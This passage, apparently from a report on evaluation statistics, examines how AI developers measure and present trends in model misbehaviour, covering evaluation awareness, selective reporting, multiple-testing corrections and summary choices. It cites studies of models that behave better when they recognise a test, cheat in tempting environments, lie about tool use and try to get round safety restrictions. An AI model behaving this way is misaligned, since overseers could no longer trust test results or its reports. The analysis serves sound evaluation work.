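A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in deployment. If a newer release recognises more tests, its measured misbehaviour can fall even if its behaviour in deployment has not improved. In the study by Williams and colleagues, separate GPT-5.2 detectors classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of production conversations. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test samples, depending on the group, but in only 0.018% of production traffic. Rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of production on every measure.

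*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example of how this can distort a trend. In an environment that tempts a model to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, a relative fall of 40%. With one line added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%, a relative fall of 87%. The added line therefore more than doubled the apparent improvement in relative terms. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

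The bias can also make a model look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. By contrast, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when awareness of a test is removed and decreases when it is added. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the effect for its own tests.

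Counting how often a model recognises a test does not measure how that recognition affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that test awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's analysis of the models' internal states. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

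A rough calculation can still put a limit on the possible distortion. Suppose awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the affected transcripts, which would otherwise have had the usual rate. If the affected share rises from 36% to 43%, the unaffected share falls from 64% to 57%, which would reduce the measured rate by 11%. A much larger improvement would need another explanation, unless awareness mainly occurs in the scenarios most likely to cause misbehaviour.

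A model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and warns that monitoring their output would miss any awareness they act on but don't state. The fall in OpenAI's evaluation-awareness category from 10.3 to 2.2 per 100,000 could therefore mean that GPT-5.4 less often suspected it was being tested, or that it less often said so.

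*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests more like deployment as one possible remedy. To measure a trend, the developer also has to apply any such change to both releases, because results from a more realistic test of the new model alone would not be comparable with the old model's results. Running both models with several statements of the test's purpose would show how much the estimated improvement depends on the stated purpose.

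## Reporting a trend without picking the improvements

A developer can measure every behaviour category correctly and still mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Suppose none of 20 categories has changed, and each has 10 expected events per release. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts then has a standard deviation of about √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45. The lowest of 20 independent normal draws is 1.87 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the largest apparent fall is typically near

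1 − e^(−1.87 × 0.45) = 57%

For example, one category might go from 14 events to 6, a fall of 57%. The next two largest falls are typically near 47% and 40%. A press release could present all three as progress on safety, although the model is no safer. The same data would usually contain a category that appears to have more than doubled.

Corrections for multiple testing do not help if the press release gives only percentages. A fall from 14 events to 6 has a p-value of 0.12, so it would not be significant even without a correction. Larger samples reduce the problem only slowly. With 100 expected events in each category, the largest apparent fall is still typically about 23%.

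### The winner's curse

Picking the largest changes also exaggerates the real ones, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a behaviour becomes 25% less common, so the expected count falls from 40 to 30. The exact test at the 5% level detects this about one time in five. With 70 events in total, a significant result requires a split at least as uneven as 44 to 26, which is a fall of 41%. The average significant fall is about 47%, nearly twice the true one. Developers who publish only significant changes will therefore almost always overstate this fall when they report it.

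The simplest remedy is to pick the category in one sample and estimate the change in another. The fresh sample has to cover both releases. If the developer regrades only the new release in the unchanged category above, its count will return to about 10, but that is still a 29% fall from the old count of 14. If there is no fresh data, the multilevel model described earlier can shrink the estimate.

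### Intervals for selected categories

Ordinary 95% intervals are no longer guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time when a developer selects which results to report. If nothing has changed and the developer reports only significant results, every reported interval excludes the true ratio of 1, because a result is significant only if its interval excludes 1.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of the reported intervals that miss their true values. To hold it at q after selecting R of m categories, the analyst gives each selected category an interval with confidence level

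1 − Rq/m

If all m categories had intervals at this level, about Rq of them would miss the true value. Even if the analyst selected all of those, they would make up only a share q of the R intervals reported. The full proof also allows for R depending on the data. It covers independent categories and simple selection rules, such as a p-value cutoff or the largest falls. Dividing q by the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor, 3.6 for 20 categories, extends the result to any dependence between categories.

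In the earlier example with 50,000 turns per release, three of 20 categories were significant at the 5% level. Keeping the FCR at 5% then requires intervals for those three at the 99.25% level (1 − 3 × 0.05/20).

| Behaviour category | Events | Ratio | Ordinary 95% interval | FCR-adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 33 → 103 | 3.1 | 2.1 to 4.8 | 1.8 to 5.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 6 → 18 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 9.2 | 0.85 to 14 |
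| Confirmation hacking | 23 → 9 | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.88 | 0.11 to 1.1 |

After the adjustment, only the interval for lying about tools excludes the possibility of no change. A developer who highlights one category out of 20 needs a 99.75% interval, the same as under Bonferroni. The adjustment widens the intervals but doesn't change the estimates, so a headline figure taken from the "Ratio" column is still subject to the winner's curse.

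### Other ways to pick a result

The choice of baseline can reverse a trend, as it did for harassment, and it also makes false improvements larger. If a developer can compare the new release with any of three earlier ones, the largest apparent fall among the 20 unchanged categories grows from about 57% to about 63%.

Picking the time window has the same effect. Suppose a deployment has four equal periods with 10 expected events each. The quietest period will have 6.9 events on average, which looks like a fall of about 30% from a well-measured baseline.

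Splitting the data into subsets makes this problem worse because each comparison has fewer events. If the developer splits the 20 categories by five languages, and each of the 100 combinations has two expected events for both the old and new models, about eight combinations will go from at least two events to none by chance. The developer could then mistakenly report that the new model had eliminated eight problems.

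Measuring changes as differences instead of ratios can reverse their ranking. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremism rose the most by ratio, becoming more than five times as common, but it added only 3.8 events per 100,000 turns. Lying about tools rose by a smaller factor but added 142. Evaluation awareness fell the most by ratio, and confirmation hacking fell the most by difference.

Developers can also choose whether to report misuse benchmarks as the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt or within several. Gray Swan reports that attackers seeking help with chemical weapons have a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance within 15 attempts would be about 19%. Under the same assumption, halving a weaker model's chance per attempt from 20% to 10% would lower its chance within 15 attempts only from 96% to 79%. A developer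 could report that change as either a 50% or an 18% improvement.

Even the average percentage change is biased. If one category doubles and another halves, the average change is a 25% rise. With 10 expected events per release, the average ratio of new to old counts in unchanged categories is about 1.1, which looks like a general regression. The average ratio of old to new counts is also about 1.1, which looks like a general improvement. Averaging the logarithms of smoothed ratios avoids this bias.

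### Overall summaries can disagree

A developer can avoid choosing which categories to report by publishing one figure for all of them, but it still has to choose how to calculate that figure. The table applies four summaries to the nine categories for which OpenAI published rates at every release. The severity-weighted rate uses invented weights of 10 for extremism, self-harm, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors, and 1 for the other five.

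| Summary of nine categories | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories that improved | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Total rate | +20% | −3% | +22% |
| Severity-weighted rate | −4% | +1% | +6% |
| Highest rate in any category | +1% | +26% | +24% |

For GPT-5.2, two thirds of the misbehaviours became rarer and the total fell, but the most common one occurred 26% more often than the most common one in the previous release. A developer could correctly report the first result and a critic the second. For GPT-5.1, the total rose by a fifth while the severity-weighted rate fell.

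Counting improved categories gives a change from 11.3 to 11.4 the same weight as a tripling. The count is also weak evidence, because if each of nine independent categories were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be a 25% chance that at least six would improve.

A total summed across categories mostly measures the common behaviours. In the full set of 20 categories, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented work and fabricated facts account for 57% of GPT-5.4's total. The sum also counts some responses more than once. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of users' reports about AI agents, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 reports, but its listed category counts add up to 4,902 because one report can belong to several categories. The share of responses with at least one flag is a better total because it counts each response only once.

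Severity weights keep minor behaviours from dominating the result, but they make it depend on the choice of weights. If only sexual content involving minors gets a weight of 10, the 4% fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 becomes a 47% rise. Weights also make the result depend heavily on a few events. In the collection of user reports, 79% of incidents caused negligible damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 were severe. With weights of 0 for negligible, 1 for minor, 10 for significant and 100 for severe incidents, those 121 would make up 62% of the score.

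The uncertainty of a weighted sum reflects this. If category i has xᵢ events and weight wᵢ, and the counts are independent Poisson counts, the variance of the sum is approximately

Σ wᵢ²xᵢ

If OpenAI graded 200,000 turns from GPT-5.1, the nine categories contain about 466 events, but the weighted rate is only as precise as a rate based on 164 events. The 95% interval for the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is −15% to +10% for the total and −19% to +25% for the weighted rate. Neither summary shows that the model improved or got worse.

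Reporting the worst category introduces a different bias. Among 20 unchanged categories with 10 expected events each, the largest increase is typically 2.3-fold, so a developer that led with the largest increase would report a serious regression at nearly every release, even if nothing had changed. The analyst has to compare the largest increase with the largest increases that chance alone would produce, as the tree-based scan does.

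No summary is best for every purpose, so the developer has to choose one in its preregistered plan. A sensible default is the share of responses with any flag, plus separate results for the few most serious categories. The separate results keep a fall in needless requests for confirmation from offsetting a rise in sexual content involving minors.

### OpenAI's cut-off of 1.5

Williams and colleagues tested whether their simulated deployments could predict which misbehaviours would become more common. They compared the simulations with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult real prompts, on the nine categories at three release changes, for 27 predictions each. Their main text gives results for the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations were right in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in 7. An appendix gives all 27 cases, where the simulations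 were right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The appendix prints every row, so anyone can try other cut-offs.

| Minimum change | Simulated deployment | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| 1.25 times | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 2 times | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The simulations lead at every cut-off, but the choice of 1.5 makes their lead look larger. The gap is 15 percentage points over all rows and 38 among rows above 1.5.

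Williams and colleagues do not explain why they chose 1.5, but they say they care most about errors large enough to change how common people expect a harm to be. They also attribute many of the method's failures to a fixed bias that matters mainly where rates barely changed. Another reason to leave out small changes is that getting their direction wrong is unimportant. For example, self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

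The evidence is still thin. Above the cut-off, the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened, which gives an exact paired p-value of 0.06. Over all 27 cases, the split is six to two in the simulation's favour, with a p-value of 0.29. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, although each of the nine categories appears three times. Three of the five cases above the cut-off where only the simulation was right were in the extremism category, where Challenging Prompts found no unsafe responses from either release. Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong answers, which is reasonable for a method that has to give a direction, but the ties show a lack of sensitivity more than a tendency to get the direction wrong.

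The cut-off is less fair to the paper's other baseline, which predicts that each rate will stay the same. By construction, that baseline is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case above the cut-off. The simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline's for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories above the cut-off, but for only 3 of the 9 below it. The paper reports both results, and readers need both because nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

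### How Anthropic words its comparisons

In the executive summary of its July 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". It also reports that Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, and that in a surprising number of cases the model stated an answer confidently while unsure. The summary thus includes setbacks as well as improvements, but it gives no counts or intervals for these comparisons.

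A claim that a model is the best so far especially needs an estimate of uncertainty, because a series of equally good models will keep setting records by chance. With four such models, the newest has a one in four chance of ranking first. The audit's thousands of sessions make a record due only to chance less likely, but a reader can't judge how much less likely without an uncertainty interval for the difference in scores.

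In the same summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5 tried to get round safety restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 did, but it gives only an upper limit of 0.01%. Rates of 1 and 9 per 100,000 are both below that limit. If both rates are really 9 per 100,000, Anthropic would need about 1.1 million completions from each model to have 80% power to show that the new rate is at most 1.5 times the old one. It may well have that many, and publishing the two counts would settle whether the rates are similar.

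The September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 include some much larger regressions. In tests with long conversations, safe responses fell from 96% for Fable 5 to 73% on surveillance, and from 79% to 65% on influence operations. Anthropic published these figures, which critics can use and a selective report would have left out. On biological weapons, the rate of safe responses fell from 94% to 73% through the API, but only from 92% to 89% in Anthropic's own chat product. Reporting only the API result would give a very different impression from reporting only the chat result.

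A difference between two models' rates of safe responses is more trustworthy when each model has been tested in more conversations. With 20 independent conversations per model, 19 safe responses against 15 gives a p-value of 0.18, but with 100 per model, 96 against 73 gives a p-value far below 0.001.

### A cheating rate of 0.8%

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that testers repeat each variant of the 25 scenarios five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be exactly one run.

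That reading does not fit the other scores. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, and no whole number of runs out of 125 gives either figure. Some scenarios probably have several variants, so the total number of runs could be larger. The published score is also an average of the 25 scenario rates, and that average can differ from the rate across all runs.

One cheating run in 125 independent runs would have an exact 95% interval of 0.02% to 4.4%. Repeated runs of one scenario are probably not independent, which would make the interval wider. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% according to Faisal. If the scores of 0.8% and 4.1% came from one and five cheating runs out of 125, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.2. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is even less certain. This uncertainty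 does not affect the contrast with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

Faisal describes 0.8% as a share of scenarios. With 25 scenarios, that would be a fifth of one scenario, so the denominator was misreported somewhere between the benchmark and the news report. Faisal is more careful about the choice of benchmark, and notes that Google's newest models, which did worse on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

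### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to redo the comparison and see what the developer left out. The following items make that possible.

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Every tracked category, including those that did not change | A list of improvements hides how many comparisons the developer made |
| Flagged responses and graded responses for each category and release | Exact tests and intervals need counts |
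| An interval for every change, adjusted for selection where the text singles one out | A percentage without an interval can be pure noise |
| The family of comparisons and the correction, with uncorrected p-values | Readers can then apply another correction |
| The baseline, time window, main summary and any cut-off, with the date the developer chose them | A choice made after the results can create a trend |
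| Changes to graders, definitions, system prompts and traffic, with regraded old responses | These can move a rate when the model has not changed |
| Retired and new categories, with reasons and the last or first result | A developer could otherwise drop a measure because it got worse |

For tests of AI agents, the list should also include the software around the model and the amount of computation allowed. OpenAI cites the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Two releases tested under different limits could therefore show a large trend caused by the limits rather than the models.

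OpenAI's forecasting paper meets much of this standard. It publishes all 20 categories for the last two releases, the sampling windows, the failed forecasts and both versions of the corrected analysis. Its main shortcoming for trend analysis is that it omits event counts, which readers cannot recover from rounded rates and totals.

The paper's tables show how much it can matter to leave out the event counts. They give GPT-5.2's rates both as measured and after adding half an event to each count. In the listed sample of 200,000 turns, half an event is 0.25 per 100,000, so every rate should rise by 0.2 or 0.3. Of the nine rates printed both ways, five rise by 0.1 and four do not change, which would require a sample of more than 500,000 turns. The rates may come from a larger sample than the paper lists. If so, GPT-5.2 had at least 25 self-harm events rather than the 10 that the published total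 implies, and every test based on that total understates the evidence. Adding the counts to the table would make the sample size clear.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose a press release used OpenAI's figures to make this claim, which OpenAI itself has not made:

> GPT-5.4 is more trustworthy than GPT-5.2. Needless requests for confirmation fell by 61%, false claims of background work by 48% and invented real-world experiences by 30%.

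The percentages are correct, and all three changes passed Holm's correction in the earlier example with 500,000 turns. The claim still misleads because it leaves out the categories that got worse. OpenAI puts nine categories in its group for misalignment and evaluation awareness, and their combined rate rose by 18%. A supported version would be:

OpenAI tracked nine categories of misalignment and test awareness in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, four became less common, two changed by about 1% and three became more common. Needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 turns, while lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8. One AI grader labelled the responses, and changes in users or settings may partly explain these differences.

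OpenAI could strengthen this version by adding the number of flagged responses and an interval for each change. To justify the word "trustworthy", it would need to summarize all nine categories in a way it had chosen before seeing the rates.
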